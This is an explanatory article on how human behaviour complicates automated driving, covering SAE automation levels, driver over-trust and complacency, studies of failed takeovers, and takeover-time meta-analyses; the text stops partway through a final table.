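# How human behaviour complicates automated driving: over-trust, failed takeovers and mixed traffic

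## What do automated cars expect people to do?

In automated driving, sensors and software do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. The term covers both a family car that keeps its lane on a motorway while its owner watches and a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. People affect the safety of both. Many automated cars need a driver to notice what the software misses or to take the wheel when the software reaches its limit. All of them work in mixed traffic, which means they share the road with pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, and have to predict what those people will do next. Carmakers can't control how drivers and pedestrians behave, so every design relies on assumptions about what they will do.

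### Who does what: the six levels

Regulators and carmakers sort these systems on a scale from 0 to 5, set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International. The US road-safety regulator uses the scale in all its publications and rules. Three questions are enough to place a system on it: who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, and who acts when the system fails or reaches its limit.

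| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Acts at the limit | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and car, one task each | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 2: partial automation | Car | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 3: conditional automation | Car | Car | Driver, when asked | Set conditions |
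| 4: high automation | Car | Car | Car | Set conditions |
| 5: full automation | Car | Car | Car | Wherever a human could drive |

At Level 2 the driver must watch the road constantly and remains responsible for driving, even with both hands off the wheel. The car does not have to warn the driver of hazards, and often it cannot, because its software does not recognise everything on the road.

A Level 3 car lets the driver look away, but the driver must resume control (a takeover) when the car signals for it (a takeover request). SAE International distinguishes being receptive to such a signal from monitoring: a person can hear a fire alarm without having been monitoring it. A Level 3 car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. If nobody responds, it may carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing to a stop, sometimes in its own lane. SAE International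 requires a Level 4 car to reach safety by itself in every case, but does not require this of a Level 3 car. Everyone aboard a Level 4 car is therefore a passenger while the system is on, including anyone behind the wheel, and a Level 4 taxi can carry passengers with no driver on board (driverless operation).

The level describes the feature in use, not the car. One vehicle can have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams, so the role of the person in the driver's seat can change several times during a single commute.

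The levels also describe what people are supposed to do. In SAE International's own example, a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on "still has the role of driver", even while neglecting it. The manufacturer decides a feature's level, which can't be determined by testing the car because it depends on how the manufacturer intended the driver and the car to divide the work. "Level 2" on a specification sheet is therefore a claim about how the work should be shared, and is not evidence that the driver does their part.

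### Operating conditions

Every system below Level 5 has operating conditions, which are the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances its makers designed it for. These conditions, for which the standard term is "operational design domain", can be very narrow. SAE International's examples include a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

BlueCruise is a partial automation system that Ford sells to the public. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines two 2024 collisions involving the system. In the 2022 cars that crashed, the hands-free mode worked only up to 80 mph and only on certain motorways for which the car had detailed maps, with limits on lane width and how tight the curves could be. It also needed visible lane markings on both sides.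 Roadworks with a reduced speed limit did not switch it off, although closed or narrowed lanes usually did.

A driver on a mapped motorway, at a legal 70 mph, can meet every condition for hands-free driving and still be the only dependable means of stopping for a broken-down car. Above 65 mph, the cruise control in these cars does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car at long range, and braking suddenly for nothing endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system and may still act, but Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect the current generation to detect a stationary car reliably enough to brake for it at high speed and at night. Ford warns in the owner's manual that the cruise control is not a crash-avoidance system,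 but does not mention the 65 mph threshold there.

### How many people use these systems

Partial automation is now an ordinary consumer product. Ford drivers passed one billion hands-free miles in the autumn of 2026, five years after the launch of BlueCruise, as Dnistran reported in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. That total covers all driving with the hands-free mode on, whatever the driver was doing. Ford put more than half a million equipped vehicles on the road in 2025, 80% more than the year before, and many other carmakers offer similar systems. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. drivers’ perceptions and attitudes toward vehicle automation, 2019–2025* surveyed US drivers with some knowledge of the technology and found that preferences shifted towards Level 2 over the period, while comfort with riding in driverless taxis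 fell.

Driverless taxis are fewer, but their number is growing quickly. Waymo, the American operator owned by Alphabet, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or roughly 357,000 a week, according to state data discussed by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The article also reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles without a passenger. The Chinese company Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its quarterly results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its rival WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026). Baidu's service,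 Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October and had covered more than 390 million kilometres (about 240 million miles) in automated mode, as 杨 (2026) reported in *百度Q3财报*. The owners of one carmaker's vehicles have driven roughly four times that distance hands-free.

Driver-assistance systems and driverless taxis pose different human problems. With driver assistance, the main worry is that drivers will stop paying attention, because they must stay alert through long stretches with almost nothing to do. The driver also handles encounters with other people on the road, such as a cyclist who wobbles or a pedestrian who waves the car on. A driverless taxi has no driver to become inattentive, but its software must interpret what cyclists and pedestrians are doing without a driver's judgment. It can get some help from remote assistance, in which a distant worker responds to the car's requests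 for information or suggests a route but does not steer. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote worker looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty bag and instructs the car to continue. Evidence about either kind of system is therefore a poor guide to the other. For example, a good safety record for driverless taxis does not show that the owners of Level 2 cars are watching the road.

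### Four assumptions about people

Designers of partial automation assume that the driver keeps watching. In the owner's manual for the Ford cars, the driver's duty is to keep "your eyes on the road at all times". SAE International accepts the short glances away that drivers in ordinary cars make to read a sign or tune a radio. Either way, the driver has to catch whatever the car misses, which happens rarely and unpredictably. Investigators and researchers have found many drivers who do not keep watching. As a safeguard, carmakers have fitted driver monitoring systems, which use sensors and software to infer whether the driver is attentive and warn the driver if not.

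They also depend on the driver taking over in time. At Level 2, this need can arise without any signal, so the driver must see the hazard, realise that the car won't deal with it, and act. A Level 3 driver gets a signal and several seconds to respond, but SAE International does not specify how many. The time a person needs depends on what they were doing when the request came and on what the road requires, which might be gentle braking or a swerve around a crash.

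A driver must also know which mode is active, which can be hard to tell from the dashboard. A false belief about which mode is on, or what it requires, is called mode confusion. The Ford cars have a hands-free mode and a hands-required mode, each with its own icon. If the driver presses the accelerator and goes past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the car automatically switches to hands-required mode. The driver must watch the road in both modes, so confusing them affects only what the driver does with their hands. In a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3, the same sort of error could leave a driver reading email when they need to be watching the road.

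The last assumption is that people outside the car will behave predictably. SAE International's definition of the driving task includes recognising other road users, preparing to respond to them, and signalling or gesturing to them. A human driver does most of this at Level 2, but from Level 3 upwards the software does it, and has to predict from a person's position and movement whether they are about to step off the kerb. The natural basis for that prediction is how people have behaved around ordinary cars, but they may act differently around a car they know has no driver, or one they have learned will always stop.

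### Bainbridge's ironies

Doubts about the driver's role predate automated cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where automatic control had reduced skilled operators to watching. She argued that designers who think people are unreliable try to remove them from the system, but leave them the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate". People are therefore left with the difficult tasks, whether or not they are good at them.

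Automation then erodes the skills a person needs for these tasks, because manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has spent long enough only monitoring may have become a novice again. A person also usually has to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

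Operators also lose track of what the process is doing. Those who controlled a plant by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must step in suddenly has no such feel and acts on very little information. Bainbridge described the job of monitoring automation as "very boring but very responsible", and cited laboratory studies which had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She added that operators will not check a system properly if it has worked acceptably for a long time, which researchers now call automation complacency. A classic remedy was to make operators write down the readings, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

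Her advice on timing also applies to cars. If a process can safely keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is workable. If a failure unfolds within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. Where that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. A car travelling at 70 mph would reach a stopped car 150 metres ahead in less than five seconds.

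It is unclear how far this applies to driving. Bainbridge relied on other people's studies of plant operators and ran no experiment of her own. A road offers more to look at than a control panel, and most owners of automated cars still drive by hand every day, which should slow the loss of skill. But plant operators had training, alarms and a supervisor to call, while a car buyer has only the owner's manual. Her argument gives good reasons to expect trouble, but studies of drivers are needed to show how much.

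Those studies rely heavily on two later concepts. One is situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined in 1995 as perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean, and predicting what they will do in the near future. A driver with full situation awareness sees brake lights, understands that the queue ahead is standing still, and foresees that the gap will close in four seconds. Someone who has just looked up from a film may only see the brake lights. A driver can therefore be holding the wheel and watching the road but still not be ready to drive.

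The other is calibrated trust. *Trust in Automation* (John Lee and Katrina See, 2004) describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too little leave it switched off and lose whatever benefit it has. Over-trust, or trust that exceeds what the system can do, leads people to rely on it where it will fail. Drivers find it hard to calibrate their trust because they learn mostly from what the car did last time. A driver whose Ford has braked smoothly for standing traffic at 55 mph, week after week, has good reason to expect the same at 70 mph, but the cruise control will not brake for standing traffic at that speed.

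## Why do drivers stop watching a system that usually works?

Drivers fail to supervise partial automation for three reasons. Their attention declines during long stretches when nothing happens. They also learn from the system's successes that checking rarely reveals a problem, so they check less. And some believe the car can handle situations it can't, so they may see a hazard and wait for the car to deal with it. A warning chime can help a driver whose mind has wandered, but it does little for one who is watching the road and wrongly expects the car to brake.

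### Attention fades when nothing happens

Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double-length jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour, which fits the limit Bainbridge cited. Researchers have since found the same decline in people who watch for computer intrusions, supervise semi-automated trains or monitor industrial plants, work that takes continuous effort and offers almost nothing to respond to.

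A road is more interesting than a dial, but supervising a car can still be very dull. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, put 30 Volvo employees in a car that drove itself around a test track for half an hour, following another car at about 70 km/h with no other traffic. None of them developed automation for a living. The researchers asked them to supervise the car and banned phones. All 30 looked away from the road for more than two seconds at a time, a common threshold for dangerous distraction, and 11 of them did so for more than eight seconds. The longest lapse lasted 39.6 seconds, which the driver spent staring at the middle of the steering wheel. Three people reported extreme sleepiness, and one was asleep when a stationary car appeared at the end of the drive. (The test car braked for it.)

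Phones can't explain those lapses, and boredom may explain them only in part. The researchers had told participants that the car could do the entire drive by itself, which gave them a reason to think watching was pointless.

### Steady performance teaches people to check less

Automation complacency can set in even when people have plenty to do. In two experiments reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulation on a desktop computer. They tracked a target and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand while software monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any the software missed. The share of malfunctions the software caught stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant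 software were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes one such experiment, with 24 adults, more fully. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions on four gauges. The constant software caught either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%), and participants had ten seconds to catch each of the rest. The researchers had told all of them that the software was imperfect. After the fourth block, people with the variable software were catching more than 80% of its misses, while detection stayed low among those with the constant software. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers shut the software off. People who had used the constant version then improved, but they never caught up with the others.

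In a 24-person experiment, people whose software missed seven malfunctions in a block were no more watchful than people whose software missed two. The software's consistency, rather than a high success rate, seems to have made them less watchful, although the subgroups were too small to rule out some effect of reliability. A car that behaves the same way on every daily commute has the same kind of consistency.

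When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave participants only the gauges to watch, the participants caught the failures efficiently, however reliable the software was. Complacency arose when participants had to divide their attention, and they neglected the gauges because the other tasks needed it more. A Level 2 driver officially has no competing task, but a phone can become one. The single-task result doesn't show that a driver without a phone will stay alert. If the gauges in that test malfunctioned as often as those in the 24-person experiment, there was a malfunction about every 37 seconds, whereas a good car may go weeks without needing help.

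### Why a better car may not help much

Making failures rarer helps, but it can also make drivers worse at catching the ones that remain. The number of missed interventions is the number of times the car needs help multiplied by the share of those times the driver misses. All the figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic for a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year.

| The car needs help once every | Times per year | Share the driver misses | Missed per year |
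|---|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 120 | 1% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 miles | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| 10,000 miles | 1.2 | 50% | 0.6 |

The car that needs help every 10,000 miles needs it a hundredth as often as the car that needs it every 100 miles, but its driver still misses half as many interventions. With the car that needs help every 1,000 miles, the driver misses twice as many as with the worst car. Improving the car reduces misses only if its failures become rarer faster than the driver's miss rate rises. If the driver of the best car missed every intervention, the total would be 1.2 a year, the same as with the worst car.

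A missed intervention doesn't always end in a crash, because the road may be empty or the emergency braking may work. The real miss rates could also be much lower than these. The example shows only that a carmaker can't work out the benefit of a better system from the system's own failure rate.

### Learning to look away on real roads

Studies in ordinary traffic suggest that drivers relax with experience. Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) filmed 20 volunteers for a month as they got used to cars with driver assistance. Half drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, and half drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control. After publishing *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), IIHS found errors in how the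 researchers had coded the Volvo footage. It recalculated those results and dropped the Range Rover data, which had not gone through the same checks.

In the corrected analysis, the ten Volvo drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The signs included using a phone and adjusting the controls on the console. The sample was small, and a ratio as large as 17 can arise when a behaviour is very rare at first. The researchers also counted habits rather than failures to respond to a hazard.

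Eye-movement data support this. Morando and colleagues (2021) modelled drivers' glances around the time they chose to switch off Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. The 290 cases came from about 500,000 miles of driving, according to InsideEVs. Drivers looked away from the road more with Autopilot on, and fewer of their glances were related to driving. Because the sample includes only occasions when drivers decided to take over, it may well leave out their least attentive moments.

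Looking away more can be reasonable, because a driver whose car is holding its lane on an empty road needs to check the road less often than one who is steering. But the driver can't know in advance which glance away will coincide with a failure.

### What drivers think the car can do

Some drivers look away because they overestimate what the car can handle. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports an IIHS survey of about 600 owners who regularly used one of three partial automation systems. Of these owners, 53% of those with Cadillac's Super Cruise, 42% with Autopilot and 12% with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Owners also said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted. Many had needed to take over suddenly when the car did something unexpected,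 sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been.

The gap between 53% and 12% is hard to interpret because both the systems and their owners differed. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, and Cadillac advertised it with drivers clapping along to a song, while ProPILOT Assist requires hands on the wheel and has a more modest name. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, and most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men. Owners can also be "comfortable" treating a car as self-driving without believing that it is.

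In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) gave 90 people the same car and randomly varied what they were told about it, to separate the effect of the message from that of the car and its buyers. The car was a Cadillac equipped with Super Cruise, with its logos covered. Half the participants learned about "DriveAssist" from material that stressed the system's limits, and the other half learned about "AutonoDrive" from material that stressed what it could do. Each group got the information from a booklet, a video or a demonstration on the road. Both versions contained the same essential safety information, but in the AutonoDrive video, the driver relaxed with her hands behind her head, and the narrator read the limitations quickly in a flat voice.

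All but two of the 90 participants understood that they had to keep paying attention. But before driving, the AutonoDrive group had more confidence in the car's ability to avoid a collision in each of the eight situations the researchers described, including one with a deer walking towards the lane. They were also more willing to talk on the phone or eat while using the system.

Everyone then drove about 31 miles on a motorway. Afterwards, the groups differed on only three of the eight collision situations, because the DriveAssist drivers had grown more confident in five of the eight while the AutonoDrive drivers' answers had hardly changed. Despite the careful introduction, the smooth drive led more DriveAssist drivers to believe, wrongly, that the car would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high. The share who believed this rose from 27% to 62%.

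Some of the effect of the marketing lasted. After the drive, 84% of the DriveAssist group knew that the system did not respond to vehicles on either side, compared with 44% of the AutonoDrive group. AutonoDrive drivers also kept their hands well away from the wheel for 88% of the analysed time, against 77% for DriveAssist drivers. The effect on safety is less clear. When the system unexpectedly returned control, 23% of AutonoDrive drivers and 6% of DriveAssist drivers took more than five seconds to grasp the wheel, but the branding had no statistically significant effect on slow responses. The researchers changed the name and the description together, so a new name alone might have less effect.

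Experience can correct a driver's false beliefs if the driver sees the car fail. Singer and Jenness describe a simulator experiment by Beggiato and Krems (2013) in which 51 people started with accurate, incomplete or wrong descriptions of adaptive cruise control, and their beliefs became more accurate over three drives. In a later study on real roads, also by Beggiato and colleagues, 15 new users tended to forget limitations they had learned about but never encountered. In everyday driving, people mostly don't encounter these limitations. Ford owners, for example, may not find out that their cruise control won't brake for standing traffic at high speed until they need it to.

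### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

Most remedies for inattention are based on the assumption that a driver who sees a hazard will act. Victor and colleagues tested this in two further experiments on the same track, with 76 different Volvo employees and a car that no longer intervened to prevent a crash. The car drove almost faultlessly for half an hour, then headed for an obstacle without braking or giving any warning. Drivers could glimpse the obstacle, either a filled rubbish bag or an inflatable car, on a bend about 14 seconds beforehand. The car in front then hid it until that car swerved, which left drivers about three seconds to respond.

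The 16 participants in the first of these tests had read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their own responsibility. A researcher in the back seat watched a video of the driver's face and triggered a dashboard message if the driver looked away for too long. Nobody now looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, and nobody reported extreme sleepiness. But five of the 16 drove into the bag. All five had their eyes on the road ahead for the last five seconds. None had touched the wheel in the last 15 seconds, whereas all 11 who avoided the bag had grabbed the wheel by the end.

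A rehearsal fifteen minutes earlier had not helped enough. The car had slowly drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers had not intervened.

Interviews afterwards suggested why drivers did not intervene. "I thought the car would steer away from the bag," one driver said. On a scale from 1 to 7, the five who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.45 for the others. They gave these ratings after the event, so some may have been justifying their inaction. Two of the five said they had decided not to intervene.

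The researchers then trained another 60 people in a classroom about a week before the drive and told them explicitly that the car would not brake for certain obstacles. Half of this group also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen of the 60 (27%) still crashed, compared with 31% of the earlier group. The groups were small and faced different obstacles, so the two rates are effectively the same. Across both experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit something they were looking at.

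A driver supervising an automated system has to judge whether the car will brake, while someone driving by hand knows that nobody else will. The main sign that the car won't brake is that it hasn't yet, and a driver who waits for that sign loses much of a three-second margin. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch and concluded that a design should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and shares control of the car.

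The 28% is not an estimate for real roads. None of the participants drove by hand for comparison, so some of these crashes might have happened without automation. A rubbish bag on a test track isn't frightening, and some who hit it said the test was controlled and probably not dangerous. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than most people do. Even so, the result undermines the assumption that a driver with eyes on the road is ready to act. A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, also supports the distinction between watching the road and being ready to act. Automation did not consistently change how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, but drivers using it made their first relevant manoeuvre later than when driving by hand.

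### Evidence that drivers stay vigilant

Fridman and colleagues (2019) reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. They reported that the Autopilot users in a large MIT dataset maintained "functional vigilance", meaning that they anticipated difficult situations or responded to them in time. Of the 18,928 Autopilot disengagements they examined, they judged that roughly 8,700 involved what they called a tricky situation. According to *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, drivers acted before a problem could develop in 90.6% of these cases and responded quickly in 4.5%, while the remaining 4.9% were classed as "other". The researchers found no slow responses and no missed hazards.

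None of these many cases was a failure, but they all begin with Autopilot disengaging. If a driver overlooked a hazard, left Autopilot on and came to no harm, there was no disengagement for the researchers to examine. The sample would still have included late grabs for the wheel, so their absence shows that when these drivers took over, they nearly always did so early. The sample doesn't show how often they should have taken over and didn't.

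The system in the dataset also needed a lot of help. Its drivers covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them (about 112,500 miles) on Autopilot, and met a tricky situation every 13 Autopilot miles on average. Drivers who meet trouble that often have good reason to keep watching and plenty of practice at taking over. They resemble the driver of the worst car in the invented example, who missed only 1% of the needed interventions, so their record is a poor guide to how people will treat a system that goes thousands of miles without trouble. The participants in the Volvo experiments, whose car had driven smoothly for half an hour, are closer to that situation, although half an hour is still very short.

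Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the findings as evidence that Autopilot does not make drivers inattentive. The Drive objected in *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* that the findings fell well short of proving safety concerns unfounded. That is clearly right at least for fatal crashes, because Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for every road death, nearly a thousand times the Autopilot mileage in the dataset.

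### Reports of sleeping drivers

Tesla now sells a more capable system called Full Self-Driving, which obeys traffic signals and changes lanes but is still only partial automation. Some drivers sometimes fail to supervise it. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with users of Autopilot and of a test version of Full Self-Driving. One user admitted to "just not paying attention" when the car was new. Another had sometimes forgotten to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the system switched itself off.

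In September 2026, US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked federal regulators to act on an NBC News report of 43 videos showing people apparently asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, including 17 posted that year (Shepardson, 2026, *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*). Two months later, police in Ottawa stopped a Tesla driver whose eyes were closed and whose hands were off the wheel, and fined the driver 490 Canadian dollars (Fadilpasic, 2026, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*).

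These reports are good evidence that some people sleep in moving Teslas, but they don't show how many do. Nobody knows how many sleeping drivers went unfilmed, or how many miles other drivers covered awake. A rise in videos could reflect more cars, more miles or more interest in posting such clips. Videos can also mislead. After viewers accused one Tesla driver of sleeping with Full Self-Driving on, she replied that her eyes were open in the clip, InsideEVs reported. To calculate a rate, researchers would need recordings from inside a representative set of cars, along with the distance each car covered. Krishnamoorthi asked the regulator what Tesla had told it about how often drivers disengage.

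The congressman also objected to a message that Tesla reportedly began showing drivers: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), a press release from his office, argues that it encourages people to use the system when they may be least able to supervise it. The automation might help by keeping a drowsy driver in the lane, but a tired person who follows the advice gives up steering, which demands constant small actions, for a job that is almost entirely watching.

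## How long does a driver need to take back control?

In experiments, drivers take a little under three seconds on average to make their first deliberate steering or braking input after a takeover request. It can be another half a minute before they are driving steadily. The average is also a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash. Nearly all of the data comes from volunteers in simulators, who knew they were taking part in an experiment.

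### From the request to steady driving

When a Level 3 car chimes to signal a takeover, a driver who is reading on a phone has to notice the chime, realise what it means and look up. They have to put down the phone, take hold of the wheel and move a foot back to the pedals. They also have to work out what is happening on the road, such as which lane is closed and whether a lorry is alongside, then decide whether to brake or change lanes, and carry out that decision. Finally, they have to stabilise the car, because a hurried swerve can leave it badly placed in its lane.

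Several of these steps overlap, so researchers time them separately. Eye trackers record when the driver looks at the road, and sensors record when the hands reach the wheel. Takeover time ends later, with the first deliberate steering or braking. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) report that many laboratories count the action as deliberate once the wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has been pressed 10% of the way. They also cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another activity to the wheel than to perceive and process the takeover request.

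A driver with a hand on the wheel has not necessarily understood the situation. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and noted that drivers take about the same time to get their hands and feet into position in different situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. The time to their first deliberate action, however, varies a great deal.

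Even that action comes well before the driver has full control. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) put drivers in a simulator on a virtual motorway at 70 mph and analysed the results of 37 of them. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive and, in another, when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. Each time, the driver then drove by hand for a minute.

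Drivers made few steering corrections for about the first ten seconds after the automation switched off. The corrections then rose sharply, and the car's position in the lane became more erratic. Both settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. Drivers also kept their eyes on the road more steadily when the automation switched off on schedule than when it switched off because they had looked away.

Nothing in that minute forced the drivers to brake or swerve, so the 40 seconds is not the time needed to avoid a crash. It does suggest that a driver who has just dealt with one hazard may be poorly prepared for a second. The participants had taken part in two earlier automation studies in the same simulator, so newcomers might need longer. After a takeover, some drivers are also unsure which tasks the car is still handling, which is a form of mode confusion.

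### What 129 experiments found

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. These produced 520 average takeover times, one for each condition tested. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of that range reflects what the experimenters asked people to do. Drivers in the slowest condition had a 60-second countdown, while those in one of the fastest, which averaged 0.87 seconds, only had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared.

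The researchers analysed the data in three ways. They first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as driving with and without a phone in the hand. These comparisons give the best evidence of cause and effect, but each used only 4 to 17 studies. They then looked for correlations across all 520 averages, which uses more data but can mistake one cause for another. For example, takeovers that required a complicated manoeuvre were faster, probably because experimenters tended to make those situations more urgent. Finally, they fitted a linear mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of each factor with the others held constant and gives each study its own baseline.

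The table shows the first and third analyses. The model's starting point is a takeover time of 2.15 seconds, which applies to an urgent takeover in a Level 3 car with an audible request, no other traffic to consider, and a driver who is doing a visual task but has both hands free.

| Change | Difference within experiments | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, or less urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
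| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Doing a visual task with free hands | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Audible alert | −1.41 s, compared with a visual alert alone | −0.51 s |
| Vibrating alert | −1.41 s, compared with a visual alert alone | −0.35 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Not included |

The within-experiment figures for traffic and for the two types of alert come from five or fewer studies each, so the model's smaller estimates for alerts may be more accurate. A driver looking at a phone can easily miss a light on the dashboard, so a visual alert alone is a poor choice. Once a car has a sound or vibration alert, though, Zhang and colleagues expected little gain from new kinds of alert and thought that preparing and training drivers was a better use of effort.

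They also concluded that drivers should not hold a device if the car might need them urgently, and suggested a mounted screen as a safer option. A separate meta-analysis, *Overall effects of non-driving related activities’ characteristics on takeover performance*, supports this. Takeovers took longer after activities that occupied the hands, blocked the view of the road, or involved a very different kind of thinking from driving.

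Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people aged about 70. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may be more cautious and take over sooner than they need to.

### Why more time makes drivers slower

The time budget has one of the largest effects in the table, with drivers taking longer to take over when they have more time. This is probably because takeover time measures what people choose to do as well as what they are capable of. A driver with 15 seconds to spare can check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the wheel, which a driver with four seconds has no time to do.

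Extra time can still help because drivers may use only part of it before taking over. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), included in Liang and colleagues' review, drivers with a five-second budget took over after 2.10 seconds on average, which left 2.90 seconds to complete the manoeuvre. Drivers with seven seconds took over after 2.89 seconds, which left 4.11.

Liang and colleagues call this remainder the takeover buffer:

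Time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

Across ten experiments, the buffer calculated from the experimenters' recommended time budgets averaged 6.00 seconds, while takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds. Most of a recommended budget therefore comes after the driver's first action, which fits with the slow return to steady steering that Merat and colleagues found.

A newer review of 51 studies also found that takeover times rise with the time budget, by about 1.8% for each extra second. Faster takeovers were associated with harder acceleration and braking, sharper sideways movement, more weaving and a moderate increase in crashes. Drivers react fastest when they have the least time, and those situations are also the most dangerous, so the association doesn't show that reacting quickly causes crashes.

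The newer review contradicts Zhang and colleagues by linking both urgent requests and light traffic to slower takeovers. On traffic, a direct comparison by Körber and colleagues (2016) supports Zhang and colleagues. In their experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. The conflict over urgency is harder to resolve because reviewers can classify the same situation differently.

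Experimenters recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take over. Experiments often use seven seconds, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers given seven seconds still had poor situation awareness. A driver who gets a request long before anything looks wrong may treat it as a false alarm, and Liang and colleagues think results get worse if the warning comes too early. They haven't established how early that is, and in one study older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

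One proposed solution is an adaptive time budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need in this situation and adds a buffer. This could work well for a motorway exit, whose location is known many kilometres in advance. It would help much less when the sensors detect an obstacle late, because the driver may need more time than is left.

### The slowest drivers

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 97 metres in 2.7 seconds. If the driver then brakes hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about another 81 metres to stop. An average driver, who takes 2.7 seconds, could just avoid an obstacle 180 metres away, but one who took five seconds would need about 262 metres. In ten seconds, the car covers 361 metres before any braking.

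Takeover times bunch together at the fast end and have a long tail of slow responses, so the average hides the drivers who matter most. A lognormal distribution has this shape, and it gives a rough idea of how many drivers are in the tail. For a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s*, its two parameters are:

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln(m) − σ²/2

The share of drivers who have not acted by time *t* is then 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean of 2.72 seconds and standard deviation of 1.45 seconds from Zhang and colleagues give a μ of 0.876 and a σ of 0.500. Seven seconds is 2.14 standard deviations above the mean on the logarithmic scale, so 1.6% of drivers would not yet have acted.

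| Published figures used for the curve | Not acted after 5 s | After 7 s | After 10 s |
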